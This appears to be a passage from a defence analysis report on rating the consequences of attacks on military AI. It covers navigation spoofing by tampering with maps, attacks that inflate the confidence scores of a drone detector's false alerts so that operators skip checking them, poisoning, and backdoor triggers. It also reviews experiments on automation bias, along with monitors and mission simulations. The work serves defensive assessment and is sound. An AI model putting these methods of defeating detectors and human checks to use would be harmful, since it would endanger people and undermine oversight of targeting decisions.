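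The study compared crater locations with those expected from random bombing, and Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports the results. In the 2025 area, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, against about 218 expected by chance, a ratio of 1.3. In a different area in 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

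The researchers did not know the aim points, so these ratios are not hit rates. They are also hard to compare between areas. In the 2025 area the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside the fields, so the 3.5 must come from an area with a smaller share of land outside fields. Aris (2026), in *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate*, argues that the bombs still work because Russia launches so many of them, with 8,385 launched in July 2026. Both accounts could be right, since a bomb can be much more accurate than random and still miss most small targets.

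A consequence score for an attack like this needs to include a date, because an assessor who rated the jamming of JDAM in April, July and December 2023 could have given three different scores for the same weapon.

### Navigation by camera

Ukrainian officials told the Post that the Storm Shadow cruise missile is less affected by jamming because it also compares the terrain with an internal map. Cheap drones can navigate in a similar way with a camera. A trained model often matches the camera images to the map, so an adversary could attack the AI itself.

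Visual odometry estimates movement by matching points between successive images. *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (2026) notes that trained matching models have started to outperform hand-designed ones on standard benchmarks. Visual odometry calculates each position from the previous one, so small errors accumulate. Absolute localisation compares the view with a stored map or satellite image and can remove the accumulated error.

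*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) measured the benefit of map correction on real flights without satellite navigation. Its method matches terrain heights, so the results do not test learned image matching. The errors are root-mean-square values, which give large errors extra weight.

| Flight | Distance | Odometry alone | With map correction |
|---|---|---|---|
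| Forest and open field | 606 m | 8 m | 5 m |
| Forest and open field, from a deliberately wrong starting position | 343 m | 36 m | 13 m |
| Urban | 622 m | 31 m | 10 m |

If the urban errors are treated as a weapon's scatter around its target, a weapon with an R of 10 metres would hit about 10% of the time with odometry alone and 63% with the map. The map worked better in the city than in the countryside because the city had more distinctive features.

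*NGPS* (2026) did better with a learned model that matches camera pictures to satellite images. Its error was 2.94 metres over five sequences at heights of 60 to 150 metres, 3.5 times better than odometry from a single camera and motion sensors. Giving a position fix more weight when the match looks good reduced the error by 11%. The system also predicts where to search next, which cut matching failures by 32% at 4 metres per second, a slow speed for a strike drone.

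Such averages can leave out the worst failures. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts an error under 25 metres as a success and one over 50 metres as drift, and averages the error only over the parts of the flight without drift. If nine parts of a flight had errors of 5 metres and the tenth had an error of 500, this method would give a mean of 5 metres instead of 54.5. The excluded part is the one that would exceed an alert limit. A success threshold of 25 metres is also too loose for a pontoon bridge.

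Snow, seasonal changes and bomb damage can make the ground look different from the stored image. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) matches building shapes to maps of their outlines. This method should depend less on appearance, but it requires buildings that are still standing.

None of these tests included an adversary. If one altered the stored satellite images to place every landmark 20 metres east of its true position, the match scores would stay high and *NGPS* would give the wrong fixes full weight. This would give the drone a steady 20-metre offset, at which a weapon with an R of 10 metres and a CEP of 5 metres has a 0.6% chance of a hit. Odometry could expose a sudden jump of 20 metres, but its own error was 31 metres on the 622-metre urban flight, so a 20-metre disagreement would not show whether the odometry or the image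 fixes were wrong.

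## How operators and backup procedures change the consequence of an error

If a navigation aid places a target 20 metres from its true position and nobody notices, the weapon will probably miss. If the crew notices before release and gets a fresh position from another source, the same error costs only a few minutes. Its consequence depends on four steps:

1. The model produces an error.
2. A person or a monitoring program notices the error, or nobody does.
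3. The operator overrides the output or accepts it.
4. If the operator overrides it, a backup takes over at some cost in time or capability.

A simple formula combines them:

average harm per error = (1 − n × r) × H + n × c

Here n is the chance that someone notices the error and overrides it in time, and r is the chance that the backup then works. H is the harm from an uncorrected error, and c is the loss from using the backup. Suppose an uncorrected position error wastes a whole sortie (H = 1). Getting a fresh position takes a tenth of a sortie (c = 0.1), and the new position is right nine times in ten (r = 0.9). If the crew catches 90% of such errors, each error wastes 28% of a sortie on average. If the crew catches 30%, each wastes 76% on average.

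For a detector, n is usually much higher for false alarms than for misses. A false alarm puts an object on the screen for the operator to check. A missed launcher produces no alert, so an operator who only checks alerts will never find it.

### Attack B and the operator's check

Attack B gives the drone's false alerts high confidence scores without changing which objects the detector reports. Suppose the operator checks every alert that scores below 0.8 and accepts the rest. Before the attack, 86% of false alerts score 0.4, so the operator checks those. If the operator recognises 93% of the false alerts they check, they catch 80% of the 9.8 false alerts per sortie, and about 2 get through.

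A partial version of the attack might raise the scores of only three in four low-scoring false alerts. The operator would then catch 20% of all false alerts, compared with none under the full attack, and about 8 would get through.

| Per sortie | No attack | Partial attack B | Full attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| False alerts | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Alerts the operator checks | 13.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
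| False alerts caught | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| False alerts that get through | 2.0 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Share of checks that end in a rejection | 56% | 26% | 0% |

If the crew strikes every object it has not rejected, the partial attack quadruples the number of wrong strikes, although the model's accuracy is unchanged. The attack could even look like an improvement to the operator, because there are fewer alerts to check and more of them are real.

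The damage depends on how the operator chooses which alerts to check. An operator who checked a random half of the alerts would catch 47% of the false ones with or without the attack, and about 5 false alerts would get through. Random checking is worse than the confidence rule in normal conditions but better under either version of attack B.

### Noticing that confidence scores are wrong

People are not very good at noticing this kind of distortion unaided. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph. Each participant answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

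Only 26% of people using the overconfident AI realised it was overconfident. The group adopted its wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the well-calibrated group. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 12. Underconfidence was similarly harmful because people rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their answers during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. They adopted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones, and their overall results did not improve significantly. Warning a crew about attack B might therefore reduce losses from accepting wrong suggestions but add losses from rejecting correct ones.

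People can learn to correct for distorted confidence scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right using only its confidence scores, and learned the correct answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. When high confidence instead meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants never learned to judge it well.

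Full attack B creates this reversed pattern because all the alerts left at 0.4 are real. A drone crew would also learn more slowly than the participants did, because it may not find out for days, or ever, whether a strike hit a real target.

An AI's high confidence can also make people put less effort into checking. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this in an online fact-checking experiment, although participants still gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. The calculation for attack B leaves out any loss of effort because it assumes that the operator checks every low-scoring alert equally well.

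### Over-reliance in military experiments

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army academy. It used a task that *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had tested on members of the public. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received right or wrong advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

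In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, cadets switched about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. These last two figures are more useful to a scorer, who needs to know what people do after the AI makes an error.

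Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. For cadets, it represents 229 rejections in 516 trials, and the advice was correct in only about half of those trials. Cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so correct advice would seldom have contradicted them. The count therefore seems to include many trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

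Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Such trust could also make trained users more vulnerable to an attack that fakes signs of reliability, although the experiment described the source's testing and did not show a score for each answer. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the average military today.

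A larger experiment found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. More detailed information closed the gap. The study compared responses to different sources of recommendations, so a scorer can't tell from it what share of wrong targets the participants would have caught.

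In a third experiment, AI advice had no detectable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a person who might be a threat and asked them whether to shoot. Participants made statistically similar decisions whether the AI label was correct, wrong or absent, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and participants could see the person for themselves. An operator who sees a launcher as a few grey pixels has much less information for recognizing a wrong label.

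### False alarms, intermittent faults and disuse

Attack A triples the drone's false alarms, so its operators may start to ignore alerts or respond to them slowly. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, measured this effect with 39 student pilots. The pilots flew a simulated drone and looked for targets while watching for failures in its onboard systems. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alarm when it detected a failure.

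| | No aid | Perfect aid | 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 60% reliable, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time, high workload | 11 s | 5 s | 23 s | 15 s |

Under high workload, pilots did much worse with either unreliable aid than with none. The exact percentages are uncertain, because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot faced ten failures. Wickens and colleagues cite a review by Wickens and Dixon that puts the minimum reliability for a useful aid at about 70%.

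A programme shouldn't compare this threshold with the drone's accuracy, which is high mainly because targets are rare. Precision is closer to what an operator experiences, and attack A lowers it from 65% to 29%. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a later experiment with 32 students, which included a 60% reliable aid that gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, a precision of 56%. Participants with this aid were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. These figures don't establish a precision threshold for the drone, but they suggest that attack A could make its detector worse than no detector for a busy crew.

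False alarms did more harm than misses in that experiment, partly because participants kept double-checking the gauge even when the alarm was silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found the opposite pattern, in which misses harmed performance and an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved it. A scorer therefore cannot assume that one type of error always harms an operator's performance more.

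People may underuse even a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with an aid that could catch about 93% of signals with 7% false alarms at a neutral threshold. They used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

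Abandoning a detector after an attack can reduce the number of targets found by more than the attack does. Attack C blinds the detector on one sortie in five, which lowers the average from 18 targets per sortie to 14.4. If the crew responds to a blind sortie by switching the detector off for good and searching the video by eye, it finds 10 targets per sortie. The attack lowers the average by 3.6 targets per sortie, and the crew's reaction lowers it by another 4.4.

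### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a program that watches a model in operation and raises an alarm or switches to a safer mode when something looks wrong. It could let the crew abandon the detector only on the sorties when the detector is blind. The drone normally raises about 28 alerts over 1,000 objects. If targets are scattered at random, a drone working normally has about a 0.4% chance of raising no alerts in the first 200 objects. A monitor that counts alerts could therefore detect attack C a fifth of the way through the flight. If the crew then searched the remaining objects by eye, it would find about 8 targets on the blind sortie instead of none, which would raise the average over all sorties from 14.4 to 16.

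The same monitor would be less reliable against attack A, which raises the number of alerts per sortie from about 28 to 41. Normal variation is around 5, so the increase would often stand out, but flying over more cluttered ground could have the same effect. Attack B doesn't change the count, so the monitor would have to track confidence scores to detect it. The share of alerts that score 0.9 rises from 50% to 80% under that attack.

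DoD Manual 5000.101 requires test organisations to support the monitoring of fielded systems. The Department of Defense lists automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to earlier versions or safer modes as examples. An earlier version helps against poisoning only if engineers trained it before the adversary tampered with the data. A safe mode also has to suit the mission. A reconnaissance drone can abandon its sortie and fly home, but a missile defence system that switches off during an attack lets the missiles through.

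### Controllability in car safety

The car industry already considers people's ability to recover from a fault when it rates hazards. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, analysts rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability is how well the driver or others can avoid the harm. The three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements are.

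Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied this method to neural networks that detect objects for self-driving cars. They gave the worst controllability rating, C3, to three hazards: late responses, because the driver cannot override the network in time; hidden faults, because the driver is unaware of them; and misclassifications caused by an adversary, because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. Implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, received the milder C2 because the driver may be able to regain control. All of these ratings are expert judgements that were not based on measurements of drivers.

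Pavlitska and colleagues also assessed the security of the same networks, rating each attack only for impact and feasibility. An attack with a deceptive sticker therefore has a controllability rating only in the safety analysis. The Cyber Table Top has no separate rating for recovery either, so a team that uses it should include recovery only in the impact rating.

If the team records controllability separately before combining it with severity, it can revise that one entry when a unit loses its second sensor or half its operators, without reconsidering how bad an uncorrected error would be. The controllability classes must still be narrow enough to show the attack's effect. For example, attack B would not change the rating if catching 80% of false alerts and catching 20% fell into the same class.

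In DoD Manual 5000.101, the evaluation of how well people and the system work together includes whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent bad mission outcomes. The manual sets no pass mark. Testers could introduce the errors that an attack would cause, then record what share users catch and how long they take. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's models and measures for human-machine teams as not yet comprehensive or mature, so testers may have to develop some measures themselves.

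### Checks under combat conditions

Lowering a consequence rating because a human checks the output assumes that the human will have the time and attention to check it. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, every group caught every failure when workload was low, but pilots whose aid gave false alarms missed more than half the failures when workload was high. A programme that tested only at low workload would have concluded that the false alarms did not affect the detection of failures.

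An attack can use up the time available for checking alerts. Suppose the drone's operator has an hour per sortie and tries to check every alert, which takes two minutes each. The usual 28 alerts take 56 minutes, and fewer than one false alert gets through. Attack A raises the total to about 41 alerts, but the operator has time to check only 30. If those 30 are chosen at random, about 9.5 false alerts get through. The attack triples the number of false alerts but increases the number that get through about fourteenfold.

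AI also increases the number of decisions people have to review. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes per target. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement could become a formality when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

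It is hard to establish how long reviewers spend on decisions in war. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on targets from Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong. In their view, its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. They also point out that procedures can call for personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. Even an alert, well-trained operator may then let errors through, and an experiment on individual judgement would not reveal the problem.

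A team can still count human checks as reducing the consequence of an error if it has tested them at a realistic combat workload. It should also record the result without them, because an adversary may strike when operators are busiest. In the attack A example, 9.5 false alerts per sortie get through with the check and 29.4 without it.

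## Modelling the effect of partial degradation on a whole mission

Under attack A, a busy operator monitoring one drone lets about 9.5 false alerts through on each sortie. A mission to destroy missile launchers also depends on aircraft that can reach the targets and a headquarters that assigns weapons. Whether 9.5 false alerts ruin the mission depends on how many weapons the force can spare and how well the enemy defends itself. Analysts can estimate how a partial loss affects the whole mission by having experts map what the mission depends on, writing equations for those dependencies, or simulating the mission with and without the attack.

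### Mission threads

The US Air Force has far too many systems to examine each one for every possible attack. *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from RAND, a US research institute, for choosing which systems to examine closely. Analysts first draw a mission thread, a map of what the mission has to accomplish. At this stage the map lists functions, such as "find the launcher", but not the systems that carry them out, such as a drone. The analysts then add those systems and apply several tests of how critical each one is. They study vulnerabilities and threats in detail only for the most critical systems.

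The method is meant to take no more than a few months. The map of functions changes slowly, so when a new drone replaces an old one, analysts can keep the map and redo only the part about systems.

Two of RAND's conclusions apply directly to degraded AI. The first is that redundancy gives little protection against a cyber attack, because a system and its spare usually have the same weaknesses, as two drones with the same poisoned detector do. Snyder and colleagues recommend checking for "cyber separability", which roughly means that one attack could not defeat both. The second is that an adversary who manipulates command and control can damage a mission even when no component has failed, and the usual safety techniques miss this. A poisoned detector has much the same effect when it sends a strike to the wrong place.

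The resulting shortlist is coarse because a system's place on it does not depend on how much performance it loses. The detector is critical to the launcher mission whether an attack lowers its detection probability to 0.85 or to zero. RAND calls the framework a prototype and recommends that the Air Force test it on a variety of missions.

Some expert maps do include partial losses. Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo (2016) describe a MITRE method in which experts state how a function is affected when something that supports it fails or degrades. Software then uses these statements to trace the effects up to the mission's objectives. The statements are qualitative, so the method could class detection probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 both as "degraded" and assign them the same effect on the mission.

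Fuzzy logic can make expert judgement more gradual by treating a loss as partly "low" and partly "medium". Dondo uses it for the Canadian forces in *An Approach to Estimate the Impact to Mission Functions Following a Cyber Breach*, on the grounds that no accurate mathematical model of these impacts exists. The method combines seven kinds of loss, such as recovery costs and collateral damage, with commanders' judgements of how they affect five functions: command, sense, act, shield and sustain. A higher error rate is not one of the seven, so a team would first have to translate it into one of them. Dondo reports that the estimates agree with commanders' experience, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because that experience is also an input.

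Maps like these also go out of date. *Mission Models for Cyber-Resilient Military Operations*, by Noel, Dudman and colleagues, says that current methods rely on documents and experts' memories, so they tend to show a system as its designers planned it or its users understand it, which may differ from the system in service. Dependencies also change during a mission. Noel and colleagues give the example of a trip to Munich airport by bus, underground and train, in which the bus no longer matters once the traveller reaches the underground. Similarly, a backdoor that blinds the drone's detector does no harm while the drone is still flying to its search area.

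### Functional Dependency Network Analysis

Garvey and Pinto (2009), in *Introduction to Functional Dependency Network Analysis*, replace the verbal statements with equations. They draw a mission or organisation as a network in which "feeder" nodes supply "receiver" nodes. Each node has an operability level P from 0 (worthless) to 100 (fully operable). For a receiver j with one feeder i, the equations are

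P_j = min(S, C)

S = αP_i + 100(1 − α)

C = P_i + β

The strength of dependency, α, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the receiver's performance comes from the feeder. The analyst sets it by asking how well the receiver would perform without the feeder's contribution. If the answer is 55 out of 100, then 100(1 − α) = 55 and α is 0.45.

The criticality of dependency, β, is the level to which the receiver eventually falls if the feeder becomes worthless. Garvey and Pinto explain the difference between α and β with a machine that makes 120 widgets an hour with coolant and 80 without it. They value the lower output at 55, so α is 0.45. But without coolant the machine eventually wears out and stops, so β is 0.

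In the drone's case, the detector can be the feeder and the search for targets the receiver. The crew finds 18 targets per sortie with the detector and 10 by eye. If experts value a search by eye at 55, α is again 0.45. Suppose an attack lowers the detector's operability to 60. Then

S = 0.45 × 60 + 55 = 82

C = 60 + β

The search's operability is the lower of the two, so it depends on what would happen if the detector became worthless.

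| If the detector became worthless | β | C | Operability of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew would ignore it and search by eye | 55 | 115 | 82 |
| The crew would keep trusting it and find very little | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| The search would be worthless too | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A β below 55 describes a detector that can leave the crew worse off than having no detector, like the unreliable alarms in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues. Unlike most severity scales, the equations can therefore represent both partial loss and misleading output.

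The difficult step is assigning the detector an operability of 60. Operability measures value, which need not be proportional to performance. The machine without coolant still makes 67% of its normal output, but Garvey and Pinto value that at 55. For attack A, someone has to decide what a detection probability of 0.60 and a false-alarm probability of 0.03 are worth together before using this method, and the Cyber Table Top has no rule for doing so.

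The right operability level for the detector also depends on which system uses it. Under attack A, a reconnaissance drone finds a third fewer targets, but a search munition's chance of hitting a real target falls by more than half. A single level cannot suit both unless the analyst adjusts α and β to compensate.

When a receiver has several feeders, the method averages their S values and takes the lowest of their C values. Averaging can hide the loss from one degraded feeder. If the search also depends on navigation, a radio link and an engine, all working perfectly, its S rises from 82 to 95.5 although the detector is no better. An analyst could therefore make the same attack look milder by adding healthy feeders to the model. The criticality limit prevents this if β is low enough. With a β of 10 for the detector, the search stays at 70 no matter how many healthy feeders the analyst adds.

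Garvey and Pinto's numerical example shows both effects. Three of its four basic suppliers fall to 50. One capability that depends on them indirectly falls only to 93, because the loss shrinks at each step of the chain. Another falls to 65, whereas averaging alone would have given 79.

Intermittent attacks raise a third problem. Attack C leaves the detector at 100 on four sorties and at 0 on the fifth. With a β of 10, the search is worth 100 on four sorties and 10 on the fifth, an average of 82. An analyst who first averages the detector's operability to 80 and then applies the equations gets 90. Analysts should therefore run the equations separately for each state of the detector and then average the results across sorties.

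Pinto, Keskin and colleagues later applied the method to cyber attacks in *Cybersecurity Acquisition Framework Based on Risk Management* (2020), estimating how much an attack on an organisation's computers would harm its business. Their scenarios cover the failure of single assets, then of pairs and larger groups, so even here a method designed for partial losses is mainly used to trace failures. They test the results by varying the inputs between lower and upper limits, which shows how much the results depend on the inputs but not whether the inputs are accurate.

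### Simulations with and without an attack

Analysts can change a detector's performance in a mission simulation and count what happens, without having to assign a value to the detector by itself. Musman, Temin and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, set out this approach in *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions*. They model a mission as a sequence of activities and link each activity to the computers and information it uses. They then simulate the mission to produce measures of effectiveness, such as the number of targets destroyed. To find the impact of an attack, they alter the model to reflect it, run the simulation again, and take the difference in these measures.

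In their example, a team is about to strike a target that may soon move away. At 11:30 an attack on the network cuts off data about available aircraft, though the team can still see which ground weapons it has. The simulation shows that the team can wait 10 minutes without reducing its chance of success. If it then expects the data back within another 10 minutes, it should keep waiting; otherwise, it should strike with ground weapons. The same attack can therefore do the mission no harm or a good deal of harm depending on how long it lasts, so a fixed label such as "mission critical" cannot describe its effect.

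Musman and colleagues sort the effects of attacks into six classes: degradation, interruption, modification, fabrication, unauthorised use and interception. Their example is an interruption, in which the data are either available or not. They propose adding mathematical functions that change the measures of effectiveness when information is present but wrong, but they leave those functions to the modeller. A team would have to write one to represent a detector that misses three targets in ten, and edit the model by hand for each attack. Noel and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the analyst's skill and on accurate technical information.

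MITRE's *Analyzing Mission Impacts of Cyber Actions (AMICA)* (2016) adds the attacker to the simulation. It combines a model of the mission's tasks with maps of the routes an attacker could take through the network, and represents the tactics of both attackers and defenders. This helps establish which systems an attacker could reach and when. Analysts still need another source for the effect of a changed error rate.

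More recent work often uses the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), US government software that simulates aircraft, missile sites, drones and satellites in the same battle. Hillstrom (2025), in *Advanced Analytics for Space-enabled Kill-webs (AASK)*, explains that such simulations determine the outcomes of many complicated events by chance. When a missile reaches an aircraft, for example, the software looks up the probability of a kill in a table and draws a random number. Analysts repeat the mission many times with different random numbers, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

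An analyst can represent a degraded detector in these tables by replacing a detection probability of 0.90 with 0.60 and leaving everything else unchanged. The quality of the result depends on where the probabilities come from. Hillstrom lists physical tests and more detailed simulations as sources. For a system that nobody has built yet, the probability may come from its requirements, and the simulation then shows how the mission would go if the system met them.

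Average scores at the end of a mission can also hide the effects of an attack. Hillstrom gives the example of a technology that improves one part of an operation by 20% and worsens another by 20%, so the final score hardly changes. An attack on a detector could similarly leave the score almost unchanged if it made the drones miss more launchers but also kept them away from air defences.

Hillstrom addresses this by describing each moment of the mission with simple facts, such as whether a bomber is in range, and counting how often each situation leads to each of the others. If two of three runs go from situation 1 to situation 2 and the third goes to situation 3, the estimated probabilities are 67% and 33%. Comparing these probabilities with and without an attack would show where the mission started to go wrong. Hillstrom's project aims to produce such comparisons for rival technologies in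 2027.

### Bryant's simulated drone strike

*Modeling Cyber Survivability* (Bryant, 2024) gives a rare worked example that follows an attack from the attacker's first step to the mission's losses. The example uses an invented drone, the MQ-99 Berserker, which is semi-autonomous and cheap enough to risk. An F-35 fighter controls four of these drones, two of which use small bombs to attack targets inside a defended area.

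To carry out the attack, the adversary tampers with a part before it reaches the drone and later triggers the hidden fault by radio. Bryant gives the first step a 30% to 70% chance of success and the second a 65% to 85% chance, both as 90% confidence intervals. A separate tool for modelling cyber attacks combines these estimates into an average chance of 37.4% that the whole attack succeeds, with an interval from 21.9% to 53.1%. Bryant then ran the mission in AFSIM.

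| | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated missions | 50 | 100 |
| Average targets struck, of 5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Aircraft lost per 50 missions | 10 | 42 |

Bryant turns these results into two percentages. Over 50 missions, 100 drones were exposed to the defences, and the attack added 32 losses, or 32.0% of those exposed. The drones struck 222 of 250 targets without the attack and 125 with it, a drop equal to 38.8% of all targets. The average of the two percentages is 35.4%, but Bryant allows any weighting that suits the mission.

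All three percentages are expected mission losses, so they already include the likelihood that the attack succeeds. Each simulated mission had its own chance of a successful attack, and in most of the 100 missions the attack failed. Multiplying 38.8% by 37.4% would count that likelihood twice and give 14.5%, well under half the correct figure.

The published averages also allow a simple check on what the attack did when it succeeded. Suppose every successful attack ended the mission before the drones struck anything. The other 62.6% of missions would go normally, and the average would be

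0.626 × 4.4 = 2.75 targets

The simulation gave an average of 2.5, slightly worse than expected even if every attacked mission failed completely. Chance can explain the gap. If 44 of the 100 attacks succeeded instead of the expected 37, total failure would produce an average of about 2.5, and at least 44 attacks would succeed about one time in ten.

The aircraft losses fit the same explanation. If every successful attack destroyed both attacking drones, the expected loss over 50 missions would be about 44 aircraft, and the simulation gave 42. Bryant's example therefore behaves much like binary compromise. It shows how to trace an attack's effect on the mission result, but it is little help in modelling an attack that leaves the drones flying and causes them to make more errors.

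Bryant's comparison of different kinds of threat supports the same conclusion. Bryant suggests converting cyber attacks into a probability of kill, which can include a "mission kill" that stops the drone from doing its job without destroying it, and modelling electronic warfare, such as jamming, as an overall fall in effectiveness. The second method better suits an attack that raises a detector's error rate, even if the attack arrives through a computer.

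The average number of targets struck is not enough to tell the two kinds of attack apart. In the table, one attack ends 37.4% of missions and the other lowers the chance of striking each target in every mission, but both leave an average of 2.8 targets struck. The calculation assumes that the drones otherwise hit or miss each target independently.

| What the mission requires | Attack that ends 37.4% of missions | Attack that degrades every mission |
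|---|---|---|
| Strike at least one of five targets | 63% | 98% |
| Strike at least three | 62% | 60% |
| Strike all five | 35% | 5% |

The degrading attack is far less harmful if the force needs to strike only one target and far more harmful if it must strike all five. A team should therefore record the number of targets struck in each simulated mission as well as the average.

### Inputs for a graded attack

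Simulating an attack that degrades a sensor takes more data than simulating one that turns it off, where the analyst mainly needs to know when the sensor stops working.

| Part of the simulation | Attack that turns the detector off | Attack that degrades the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | No reports | Detection and false-alarm probabilities for each target type, distance and kind of weather |
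| Links between errors | None needed | How often a miss repeats on the next look and in the other drones |
| Timing | When the detector stops | When the error rates change, for how long, and who controls the trigger |
| Crew | What it does without the detector | How often it notices the problem, and how many wrong alerts it rejects at combat workload |
| Weapons | Crew decides without the detector | Which wrong objects draw weapons, and how many weapons remain |

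A simulation that draws a separate random number for each drone treats the drones' errors as independent, so it is easy to leave out the links between them. If two drones each have a 60% chance of detecting a launcher, the simulation will have at least one of them find it 84% of the time, even if a shared fault makes both miss the same launchers and keeps the true figure at 60%.

A consequence rating assumes that the attack succeeds, so the analyst should make it succeed in every run. This matters more for an attack that degrades performance than for one that ends the mission, because a smaller effect is harder to detect when the results include runs in which the attack failed.

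Suppose an attack on Bryant's drones lowered their detection probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and the average number of targets struck fell in proportion, from 4.4 to 3.9. If the attack succeeded in only 37.4% of runs, the average would fall by about 0.18 targets. With 50 normal runs and 100 attacked ones, chance would typically shift the difference by about 0.13, so the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. If the attack succeeded in every run, the average would fall by about 0.49 targets, and the chance variation would be about the same.

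### Scenarios, inputs and an enemy who adapts

Bryant found the results very sensitive to the scenario and recommends using several scenarios that represent the planned missions, preferably as part of a simulated campaign. For a degraded detector, even the amount of clutter can change the result, as it did for the search munition under attack A. A programme that simulated only open desert could therefore underestimate the effect of the same attack near a town.

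Running a simulation more times reduces random noise but does not correct a wrong input. If each successful attack ended the mission, Bryant's interval for the attack's success rate, 21.9% to 53.1%, would by itself put the average anywhere from about 3.5 targets struck to 2.1. Extra runs could not narrow that range. MTSI, a US defence contractor that offers such analyses with AFSIM, recommends entering inputs such as the likelihood of success as probability distributions, so that the result includes a measure of its uncertainty. The same could be done for error rates, though a distribution guessed by experts can also be wrong.

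Evidence that the models match reality is limited. A review committee accredited Bryant's cyber attack tool in 2020 and again in 2023, but Bryant describes many cyber simulation tools as unvalidated and immature. Bryant proposes using component tests to check technical effects, live fire tests to check effects on the whole system, and large exercises to check effects on the mission. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) reports a partial check, in which its model and real-world data gave the same distribution for how long intruders stay in a network before somebody detects them. That supports the model's timing, but the model could still be wrong about how much damage an intruder does to a mission.

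Most of these methods also leave out how an enemy would adapt. *iMIA* (Yoon, Thukkaraju and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier frameworks, including AMICA and MITRE's mission-impact work, for often using static or predefined attack scenarios and doing little to represent uncertainty. In its simulation, attackers and defenders choose moves based on limited and sometimes mistaken beliefs about each other. The paper applies the simulation to a system that learns to recognise traffic signs from images sent by passing vehicles, and the possible attacks include data poisoning.

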